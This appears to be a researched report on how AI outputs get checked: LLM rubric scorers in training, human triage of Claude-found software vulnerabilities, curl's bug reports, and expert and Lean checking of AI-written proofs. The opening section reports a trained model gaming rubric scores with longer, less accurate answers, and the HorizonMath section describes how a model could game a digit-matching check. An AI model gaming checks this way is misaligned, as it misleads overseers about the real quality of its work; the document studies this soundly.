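The stronger scorer stopped the growth in wrong credits but did not eliminate them. A comparison before training would have understated its benefit. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about twice as many medical criteria as GPT-OSS-120B, and nearly four times as many scientific ones. During training, it gave about seven times as many wrong credits. (The first comparison used a majority vote of the panel and the second required all three judges to agree.)

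Both scorers made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when it implied a required point without stating it, or when it covered the right topic but not the exact claim. So for a team with several stages, a more accurate model may share the weaknesses of a cheaper one. The panel also consists of language models and may have the same weaknesses. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

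Even a scorer that applied every criterion correctly would not have solved the problem. In the medical run with the stronger scorer, the three judges preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers for 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by about 1 point but lowered factual correctness by 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9.

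Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics themselves encouraged this. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. A model could therefore raise its score by writing longer answers with more claims, even if more of those claims were false.

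## Human review of software vulnerabilities found by AI

A program could have checked every answer in the coding experiments, but people have to check the vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) that a model finds in real software, and they can't keep up. Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software for vulnerabilities. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) says that independent human triage and review is the step that limits how many it can disclose.

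### From candidate to patch

A candidate here is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude reports. Anthropic passes candidates to six outside security firms. A firm tries to reproduce the bug, decides whether it is real, rates its severity as low, medium, high or critical, and writes a report for the software's maintainers. The maintainers, often volunteers, then write and release a patch.

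Anthropic also sends some candidates straight to maintainers without outside review. According to the dashboard, these may include false positives, and the maintainers do the final check as well as the repair. Reports sent by either route count as disclosed once the maintainers have them, even if the public does not, as Coopersmith notes in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026).

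The table gives the running totals on two dates in 2026 and the average daily increase over the 164 days between them.

| Stage | May 22 | November 2 | Increase per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Outside reviews | 1,900 | 6,376 | 27 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 | 26 |
| Reports after review | 467 | 1,862 | 8.5 |
| Direct reports | 1,129 | 3,225 | 13 |
| All reports | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
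| Replies from maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 | 13 |
| Patches | 97 | 629 | 3.2 |

The May snapshot (Anthropic, 2026) covers only Claude Mythos Preview, while the November snapshot covers all Claude models, so part of the growth in candidates may come from counting more models. In May, Anthropic used the direct route only when maintainers asked for it, but by November it was also doing so without a request. Anthropic also found that many of its reports were duplicates of one another and stopped counting them, so three of the November totals are lower than October's, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). These changes make the increases from May to November approximate.

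With that caution, the share of candidates that the firms had reviewed doubled, from 8.3% to 16.8%, but the number they had not reviewed also grew by half, from 21,119 to 31,590. The total rose by 14,947 candidates while the firms reviewed 4,476, a verification pressure of about 3.3 new candidates for each one reviewed. If Claude found nothing more, the firms would need over three years to clear the backlog at the same rate. Some of the backlog has gone directly to maintainers, which leaves roughly 28,000 candidates that neither a firm nor a maintainer has seen.

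### What the 94.2% measures

The dashboard reports a "true positive rate" of 94.2%, which is 6,009 confirmed findings divided by 6,376 reviews. This figure is the precision among the candidates that the firms reviewed, although in statistics the term usually means the share of all real vulnerabilities that a check detects. It therefore doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities Claude missed.

It may not hold for the other 31,590 candidates either, because the firms did not review a random sample. They mostly reviewed candidates that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. According to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), these made up 6,202 of the 23,019 candidates (27%) but received 1,752 of the roughly 1,900 reviews. The other reviews, about 150, covered less than 1% of the lower-rated candidates.

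Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026) reports the same objection from Echo, a software security company, which suggested that the rate might describe only the best candidates. The May figures do not show lower precision among candidates with lower ratings. Subtracting one set from the other leaves about 139 valid findings in 148 reviews, or 94%. But the subtraction is inexact because Anthropic did a few of the 1,752 assessments itself, and there is no reason to think the 148 were chosen at random.

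If 94.2% held for the whole backlog, about 1,800 of the unreviewed candidates would be false. If the true figure were 50%, about 15,800 would be. A random sample of 200 would estimate the true figure to within about 7 percentage points, and the firms could review it in a little over a week at their recent rate.

### Seventeen reviews for each false report

The firms rejected 367 of the 6,376 candidates they reviewed, so they did about 17 reviews for each false report they removed. In May the figure was 11. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the candidates is valid, removing one false report takes

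$$\frac{1}{1-\pi}$$

reviews on average. The better the model gets, the more reviews each removal takes. If removing false reports were the only purpose, outside review would be worthwhile at 94.2% only if a false report cost the maintainers more than 17 times as much as a review costs the firm. At 50% precision, a false report would have to cost only twice as much.

But the firms also reproduce the bug and write it up, which may save maintainers more time than the filtering does. Suppose that reproducing a bug and judging its severity takes four hours, whoever does it, and that a maintainer needs one hour to absorb a finished report. If 1,000 candidates go directly to maintainers, the maintainers spend 4,000 hours on them. If the firms review the candidates first, maintainers receive 942 reports and spend 942 hours on them. Filtering out the 58 false reports accounts for 232 of the 3,058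 hours saved, and receiving the real bugs as finished reports accounts for the other 2,826.

The hours are invented, but the conclusion depends little on them as long as precision is high and a finished report saves the maintainer a lot of time. Review also raises total work in this example from 4,000 hours to 4,942, because the firms spend 4,000 hours of their own, so review makes sense only if maintainers' time is scarcer than reviewers' time.

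Reviewers also correct severity ratings. Of the 1,752 candidates that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, reviewers found that 165 (9%) were false. Another 493 (28%) were real, but reviewers did not confirm them as high or critical.

Suppose a maintainer has time for ten reports. At those rates, about six of ten unreviewed reports rated high or critical would deserve that rating. Reviewing 16 candidates first would supply ten that do, so the maintainer would receive about four more reports of serious bugs, or roughly one more for every four reviews.

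The much better ratings on Anthropic's November dashboard may partly reflect which bugs it includes. Claude and the firms gave exactly the same rating to 88% of its 1,868 findings, but these come from Anthropic's ledger of bugs that it has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic prioritizes serious ones. A bug whose rating a firm has lowered is therefore less likely to be on the list. Even there, the firms agreed with only 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings. Help Net Security describes a smaller comparison of 27 published vulnerabilities, using ratings from maintainers and independent scorers. Mythos Preview had rated eight of them critical, and one of those ratings held.

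The direct route has none of these benefits, and it accounts for 3,225 of the 5,087 reports, or 63%. This fits poorly with Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a policy under which each report "generally" reflects a finding that a human researcher has confirmed. If direct reports were as precise as the reviewed ones, only about 190 would be false, but the maintainers would have had to reproduce and rate all 3,225 to identify them.

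Some maintainers asked for unreviewed findings, and a project with its own security staff may well prefer to get them sooner. As of May, Mythos Preview had rated only 175 of the 1,129 reports sent directly to maintainers as high or critical, so most outside reviews were going to the candidates where a mistake about severity would matter most.

### Reports that wait for patches

By November the firms had confirmed 4,147 more findings than they had reported, up from 1,259 in May. Some of these are not waiting to be reported, because the confirmed total includes bugs that other people had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The ledger has 7,349 entries, only 2,262 more than the number of reports, and some of those are duplicates or withdrawn. If the ledger is complete, close to half of the 4,147 are not waiting to be reported. However, Anthropic said in May that it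 wanted to report 827 confirmed high or critical vulnerabilities as soon as it could, and according to the November dashboard, confirmed bugs are still being held back because of limited capacity.

The next delay is with the maintainers. Reports without a reply rose from 145 to 1,452, although some of those may have been recent. Reports without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. Between the two dates, Anthropic's count of reports grew more than six times as fast as its count of patches.

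In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches: most reports were still within the 90 days its policy allowed before publication, it was probably missing patches that maintainers had released without announcing them, and maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down, and a bug of high or critical severity took two weeks on average to patch.

The first reason cannot explain the November figures for the older reports, because the 90 days had passed by late August for all 1,596 reports in the May count. Even if all 629 known patches fixed bugs from that group, they would cover only 39% of it. The true share could be higher if some of the 1,596 were duplicates or if Anthropic missed patches. But the security company VulnCheck found several ledger entries where the patch seemed to come before Anthropic's report, so some of the counted patches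 may not be due to the program.

Human review may limit how many vulnerabilities Anthropic discloses, but judging by these figures, maintainers' time seems to limit how many get fixed. If the firms doubled their output to 54 reviews a day and patches continued at about three a day, the extra findings would wait for patches instead of reviews. More reviewing could still help maintainers choose which bugs to patch first, since it would give them more reliable severity ratings.

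HackerOne, a company that receives and sorts vulnerability reports for other organisations, has seen a similar imbalance. According to *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis* (Rice, 2026), submissions in March 2026 were 76% higher than a year earlier, and the valid share held steady at about 25%. Organisations fixed only 19% more vulnerabilities, so the number of valid reports per fix rose by nearly half. HackerOne sells services for handling reports, so it has an interest in calling this a crisis.

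Some funders have responded. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had spent 80% of its payouts on finding flaws and 20% on fixing them, stopped taking new submissions. HackerOne said AI had changed the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them (Slashdot, *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*). In August, TNW (2026) reported that Anthropic was putting $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security whose purposes include grants for patching.

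For reports sent from January 1, 2027, Anthropic aims to publish details after 30 days for high and critical vulnerabilities and 45 days for others, or when a patch is released, if sooner. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for another 14 days. Unless patching speeds up, reporting more bugs under these deadlines would expose more unpatched ones to attackers. However, Anthropic has also committed to seek agreement on a sustainable pace before sending any project a large number of findings.

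### curl before and after its bug bounty

When most reports are false, reviewers have to check more of them to find each real vulnerability. curl is a program and software library for transferring data. Its lead developer, Stenberg, estimates in *The pressure* (2026) that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. The project began paying rewards for valid vulnerability reports in April 2019. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg announced that the rewards would stop on January 31, 2026, to reduce what he called "terror reporting". The share of valid reports had reportedly fallen below 5%.

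When only 5% of reports are valid, nearly every review removes a false report, but curl's small team had to do about 20 reviews to find one real vulnerability. A bounty also encourages weak reports, because people earn money if a report is valid and lose almost nothing if it isn't, especially when a language model writes it. By ending the bounty, curl tried to reduce the number of reports submitted.

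In February, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, wrote that fewer reports were arriving, though it was too early to draw conclusions and some worthless AI-written ones still came in. The project had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, and it returned to HackerOne in March. From then on, according to Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, junk reports were no longer a problem, although almost every report involved AI. The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities returned to about 15% or 16%.

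It is hard to say how much of this was due to ending the bounty, because AI tools were improving at the same time and the project had changed platforms twice. The team also had more reports to review. By April, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, put the rate of reports at a little over double that of 2025. If 100 reports used to contain 5 real vulnerabilities, the 200 that now arrive in the same time contain about 31, so precision has tripled. The number of reports that are not vulnerabilities has also risen, from 95 to 169.

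In May, Willison (2026), in *The pressure*, quoted Stenberg as saying that reports were arriving at more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg also found that few reporters help to fix the problems they report. He advises them to begin with a short explanation written by a person and to supply a patch and a program that reproduces the bug. Without that program, he notes, the maintainers have to write one. Anthropic's outside firms provide much of what he asks for.

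The team changed its process again on October 26, and now asks people to submit low- and medium-severity reports in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg expects this to spread the work across more people without reducing the work per report. Public reporting also gives attackers more time to exploit a flaw before users have the fix, so high- and critical-severity reports stay private. Separating the two groups takes little effort, since the team could quickly judge over 90% of recent submissions to be below high severity.

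A precision figure also depends on who judges the findings. curl's maintainers treat a reported problem as an ordinary bug if they find it poses no, or almost no, security risk. Stenberg aims to reject more claimed vulnerabilities that would not harm any users or existing applications. The firms' figure counts a real bug as valid even if it lies outside the risks a project tries to protect against. A finding could therefore count as valid on Anthropic's dashboard but not as a vulnerability at curl.

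Checking a reported bug against the project's own definition of a vulnerability could save maintainers work that checking only whether the bug is real would not. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports several hundred open-source projects, scanned 230 of its code repositories with a Claude model in August 2026. Its *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) describes how 75 project committees first wrote their definitions as threat models, which state what each project trusts, which boundaries must hold and which risks are out of scope. The foundation's security team reviewed every threat model before using it.

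Scans with a reviewed threat model cost about a fifth less than scans without one, and the projects could leave out findings that fell outside it. The foundation also ranks its reports by what a maintainer should deal with first, given how people use the software, so a severe flaw in code that nobody reaches does not go to the top. It says false positives are low but gives no counts of findings or fixes, so the saving in maintainers' time is still unmeasured.

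## Expert and formal checking of AI-written proofs

A proof can be correct without answering the question that someone meant to ask. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports how often this happened when Google DeepMind ran an AI agent called Aletheia on the Erdős problems, a collection of more than a thousand questions from the mathematician Paul Erdős that Thomas Bloom maintains on a website. Aletheia attempted 700 problems that the site listed as open, an AI verifier screened its solutions, and mathematicians graded those that passed.

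### Sixteen readings for each useful answer

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Solutions that passed the AI verifier | 212 |
| Solutions that people could grade | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct for the problem as intended | 13 |

The other 12 solutions were too ambiguous to grade. The run therefore took 212 readings to get 13 useful answers, or about 16 readings per useful answer. The readings varied in length, and the slowest work probably went into the 27 that remained after a first round of human reading.

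If people had read a solution to every problem and found the same 13, they would have read 54 solutions for each one they found. The verifier removed about 70% of the reading, but these counts can't show how many good solutions it also removed.

According to the abstract, five of the 13 solutions were seemingly new and eight were already in the literature, but the body of the paper puts the split at four and nine. Each new solution therefore took an average of 42 or 53 readings, depending on the count. Two of the four new solutions in the body answer only part of a question. For one problem, Aletheia did little more than summarise two earlier papers, one of which Bloom's page already mentioned.

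*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate. It notes that the 13 mix proofs with literature searches, and that the 700 rely on the website's labels rather than an independent judgment that each problem was open. Feng and colleagues themselves conclude that the 13 had stayed open because of obscurity rather than difficulty.

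Checking whether a solution is new takes expert time, even after everyone agrees it is correct. For a harder version of problem 75, a DeepMind model gave essentially the same argument as an old paper by Erdős and two co-authors, without citing it. The researchers searched the model's logs and struggled to tell whether it had rediscovered the argument or copied it.

### Correct proofs of unintended statements

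Of the 200 graded solutions, 137 had serious flaws. These are ordinary false acceptances that a better check of the reasoning would remove. Another 50 were technically correct but did not answer the problem as intended, and the remaining 13 were useful. A perfect check of the reasoning would pass all 63 correct solutions, so people would still have to read about five solutions for each useful one.

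Problem 654 shows how close the two readings can be. It asks whether, among $n$ points in the plane with no four on a circle, some point must have nearly $n$ different distances to the others. Aletheia found a counterexample with half of the points on each axis, at plus and minus large powers of 3 on the vertical axis and of 2 on the horizontal axis. A circle meets each axis at most twice, and the choice of powers rules out a circle through two points on each axis.

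A point on the vertical axis is equally far from $x$ and $-x$ on the horizontal axis, so the $n/2$ points there give it only $n/4$ different distances. The points on its own axis give at most $n/2-1$ more, so the total is below $3n/4$. This settles the question as stated on Bloom's site. But Erdős had elsewhere also required that no three points lie on a line, and all of Aletheia's points lie on two lines. Aletheia identified the extra condition and tried that version too, but its answer was wrong. Feng and colleagues count the solution as partial.

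One of Erdős's own papers misstated problem 75, and Bloom's site copied that statement accurately. Feng and colleagues learned that it was not the intended version only after they had a correct solution and consulted outside experts.

These solutions resemble exploits such as the cache-eviction policies that kept every token, because they pass the check without achieving its aim. Here, however, the flaw is in the question, so any checker that takes the question as given would miss it, including a second AI verifier or a program that checks every logical step.

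Such a solution can still be worth reading because it shows what is wrong with the statement. *h1* (2026), which describes a system for proving theorems by computer, lists eight results on a public set of formal conjectures. The system proved two of them only after its developers corrected the statements.

### What Lean certifies

To use Lean, someone writes the theorem as a formal statement and then writes a proof of it. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If the kernel accepts the proof and has no bugs, the statement is true given the axioms. No reader has to follow the argument, which may run to thousands of lines. This would catch flaws like those in the 137 solutions, but it doesn't show whether a result is new, interesting or the one described in its title.

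A Lean file also needs a quick inspection for three shortcuts, all of which a program can find automatically. An author can put the placeholder `sorry` where a proof should be, and Lean will issue only a warning. An author can also add a new axiom that assumes the conclusion. The third shortcut is the command `native_decide`, which runs compiled code and takes its answer as proved, so the proof depends on the compiler as well as the kernel. When *h1* disallowed that command, a rival method lost 35 accepted proofs across nine runs, though those theorems may well be true.

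Formalizing a proof used to be slow specialist work, but there are signs that AI models have made it much faster. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalizing and verifying it took another 17, about a fifth as long. This is only one case, however, and it comes from a company with a great deal of computing power.

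*LeanMarathon* (2026) tested an AI formalization system on two recent papers about Erdős problems. In three runs that its developers describe as autonomous, the system formalized seven theorems without leaving any placeholders. Formalizing proofs in other fields can take more effort, because someone may first have to define the basic objects in Lean.

Once a proof is in Lean, the reader has to check the statement. OpenAI's August 2026 release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, is 249 pages long. According to *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a blog post on the release by the company noze, a reader who trusts Lean can examine twelve formal statements instead. The reader also has to examine the definitions behind them, since a wrong definition, like a missing condition, changes the theorem.

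With Lean, an expert can read the formal statement once instead of reading every attempt that passes the preliminary check. Lean's kernel can then check any number of attempts against that statement. This works only if the statement correctly expresses the theorem. If it has a loophole, a system that keeps trying until Lean accepts something is likely to find it.

### A formal statement that is too easy

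Erdős and Ernst Straus conjectured that, for every whole number $n \ge 2$, the fraction $4/n$ is the sum of three fractions with numerator 1. For example, $4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20$. A first attempt to state this in Lean might read:

```
theorem erdos_straus (n : ℕ) (hn : 2 ≤ n) :
  ∃ x y z : ℕ, 0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ 0 < z ∧
    4 / n = 1 / x + 1 / y + 1 / z
```

The last line looks like the formula on paper but means something different, because `ℕ` stands for the natural numbers and Lean's division of natural numbers discards the remainder. For every $n$ above 4, `4 / n` is 0. Setting $x$, $y$ and $z$ all to 2 makes the right-hand side 0 as well, and the remaining cases of 2, 3 and 4 are just as easy. The kernel would correctly accept a proof of a few lines, but that proof would not bring the conjecture any closer to a solution. Writing `(4 : ℚ) / n` instead makes Lean use fractions, which restores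 the intended meaning.

A person who knows Lean would spot this quickly. Spotting other mistakes requires knowledge of the subject. Vaught's conjecture, in logic, says that certain theories have either at most countably many different countable models or as many as there are real numbers. The continuum hypothesis says that no size lies strictly between those two, so it implies this version of the conjecture. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems for testing AI, excluded the conjecture for that reason.

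Sometimes nobody is sure exactly what statement needs to be proved. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a Lean proof by the AI system Aristotle of a problem that was vaguely worded on Bloom's site. Lean could confirm the proof for one reading of the problem, but people had to decide whether Erdős intended that reading.

Automated provers can help find misstated problems. If a prover settles a famous open problem within minutes, the formal statement is probably wrong. Formal Conjectures, a public collection of open problems written in Lean, relies on careful human review. Its maintainers also plan to run DeepMind's AlphaProof on the statements from time to time, according to Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures*.

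Suppose that 50 of 1,000 formal statements are wrong, and that a prover quickly settles 25 of those but only 5 of the 950 faithful ones. Then 25 of its 30 quick results are for wrong statements. A quick result becomes a weaker sign of a mistake as provers improve. If a stronger prover quickly settles all 50 wrong statements and 95 of the faithful ones, only 50 of its 145 quick results are for wrong statements, and people have to read the other 95 statements unnecessarily.

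### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published on October 6, 2026, fall into 372 families, each with a main result and sometimes companion arguments or alternative proofs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the unreleased model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems and that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough. Because of that selection, 372 out of 4,000 isn't the model's success rate.

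In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says only that "many" of the proofs have Lean versions and that more will follow. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the repository states that about 42% of the main results have them. If each family has one main result, about 156 families have a Lean proof and 216 do not.

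OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and warns that some results without a Lean proof could have problems. A company representative put the share published without full verification at about 50%, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. That estimate may be based on a different way of counting the results.

In August, OpenAI formalized its proofs and took responsibility for their correctness. In October, it released roughly half or more of its results without a complete final check, although it told readers so. This moved it from the stricter of the two acceptance policies described at the start close to the looser one.

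Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a single sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. According to Mint, OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Fakti credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the sign error, while Infobae credits outside experts.

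Seventeen of 722 is 2.4%, but this is not an estimate of the error rate, because nobody has reported how many manuscripts have been read closely. The three withdrawals show that errors can spread through manuscripts that depend on each other. A reviewer with little time should therefore begin with the results that other manuscripts use.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. As of October, mathematicians had not confirmed the most striking claims, which include proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science and of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI said its involvement was not an endorsement, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

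An expert who needed two weeks to read each of the 216 main results without a Lean proof would take more than eight years to read them all. The model produced them in the equivalent of about 650 hours, based on OpenAI's average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result. Experts could estimate the error rate much sooner by reading a random sample. If they read 30 of the 216 and found no errors, the error rate among the 216 would probably be below 10%.

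Poor writing makes AI-written proofs harder to check. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Monash University mathematician Melissa Lee says a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. When Lee asked ChatGPT about the results, it labelled at least one of the high-profile claims a serious hallucination. This is weak evidence of an error, since DeepMind's AI verifier passed 137 flawed solutions and a model can presumably reject a correct proof too.

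A Lean version would not make an AI-written proof easier to understand. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) describes the response to OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026. Several leading mathematicians wrote a short version that people could follow, checked it themselves and traced its main ideas to earlier work. Doing the same for hundreds of results would require far more expert time than confirming that they are correct.

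Some mathematicians also suggest that the model posed certain questions in the release, because they doubt that anyone at OpenAI thought of questions so specialised. If so, there is no earlier version to compare the statement with, and an expert has to judge whether the question was worth asking.

### Problems with answers that are cheap to check

A team can avoid much of this work by choosing problems whose answers a program can check. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents HorizonMath, a set of 113 mostly unsolved problems of this kind. Each answer must be a definite object, such as a number or a graph, rather than a written proof.

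| Problem | What the model must find | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Closed form | An exact formula for a constant | Compare up to 20 digits with the numerical value |
| Better bound | An object that beats the published record | Measure the object |
| Existence | An object that nobody has found | Test every required property |

Most leading models solve fewer than 10% of the problems, but GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each found three new results. People had to write the checks only once, so checking each new attempt takes only computing time.

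The check on closed forms doesn't prove that a formula is exact. The number $e^{\pi\sqrt{163}}$ differs from the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744 by less than one part in $10^{29}$, so a comparison of 20 significant digits would wrongly treat them as equal. Such coincidences are rare. Wang and colleagues describe a formula that passes the check as a high-confidence conjecture until someone proves it.

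A more practical worry is that a model could exploit the check by calculating the constant to 30 digits and writing the result as a fraction with a huge denominator, which would match perfectly but explain nothing. HorizonMath forbids this but relies on another language model to spot violations, so this part of the check can fail. Its prompts show at most five digits of the constant to discourage fitting, though a model that can run code could often compute more from the definition.

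The other two kinds of check are exact if the program tests every required property, which some of the checks in AlphaEvolve's mathematical searches did not. But neither kind can establish that a result is new. A construction may beat the record in HorizonMath's files and still match one in a paper that nobody had found. Most of the 13 Erdős solutions likewise turned out to match results in overlooked papers.

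Accepting only answers that are quick to check has a larger drawback, which is that it limits the questions a team can ask. The Jacobian conjecture says that if a certain determinant of a polynomial map is a non-zero constant, the map has a polynomial inverse. Wang and colleagues mention that Claude Fable 5 found an explicit counterexample in three dimensions. A computer algebra program can check it quickly by computing the determinant and finding two inputs with the same output. If the conjecture had been true, no single example could have proved it, and someone would have had to check a proof. The team could therefore disprove a conjecture like this one but never prove it.

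Even a counterexample may need a proof. For problem 654, a program could confirm that, in Aletheia's construction with 40 points, no four points lie on a circle and no point has 30 or more different distances to the others. It could do the same for 400 points. But the question is about every large $n$, and only the argument about powers of 2 and 3 covers them all.
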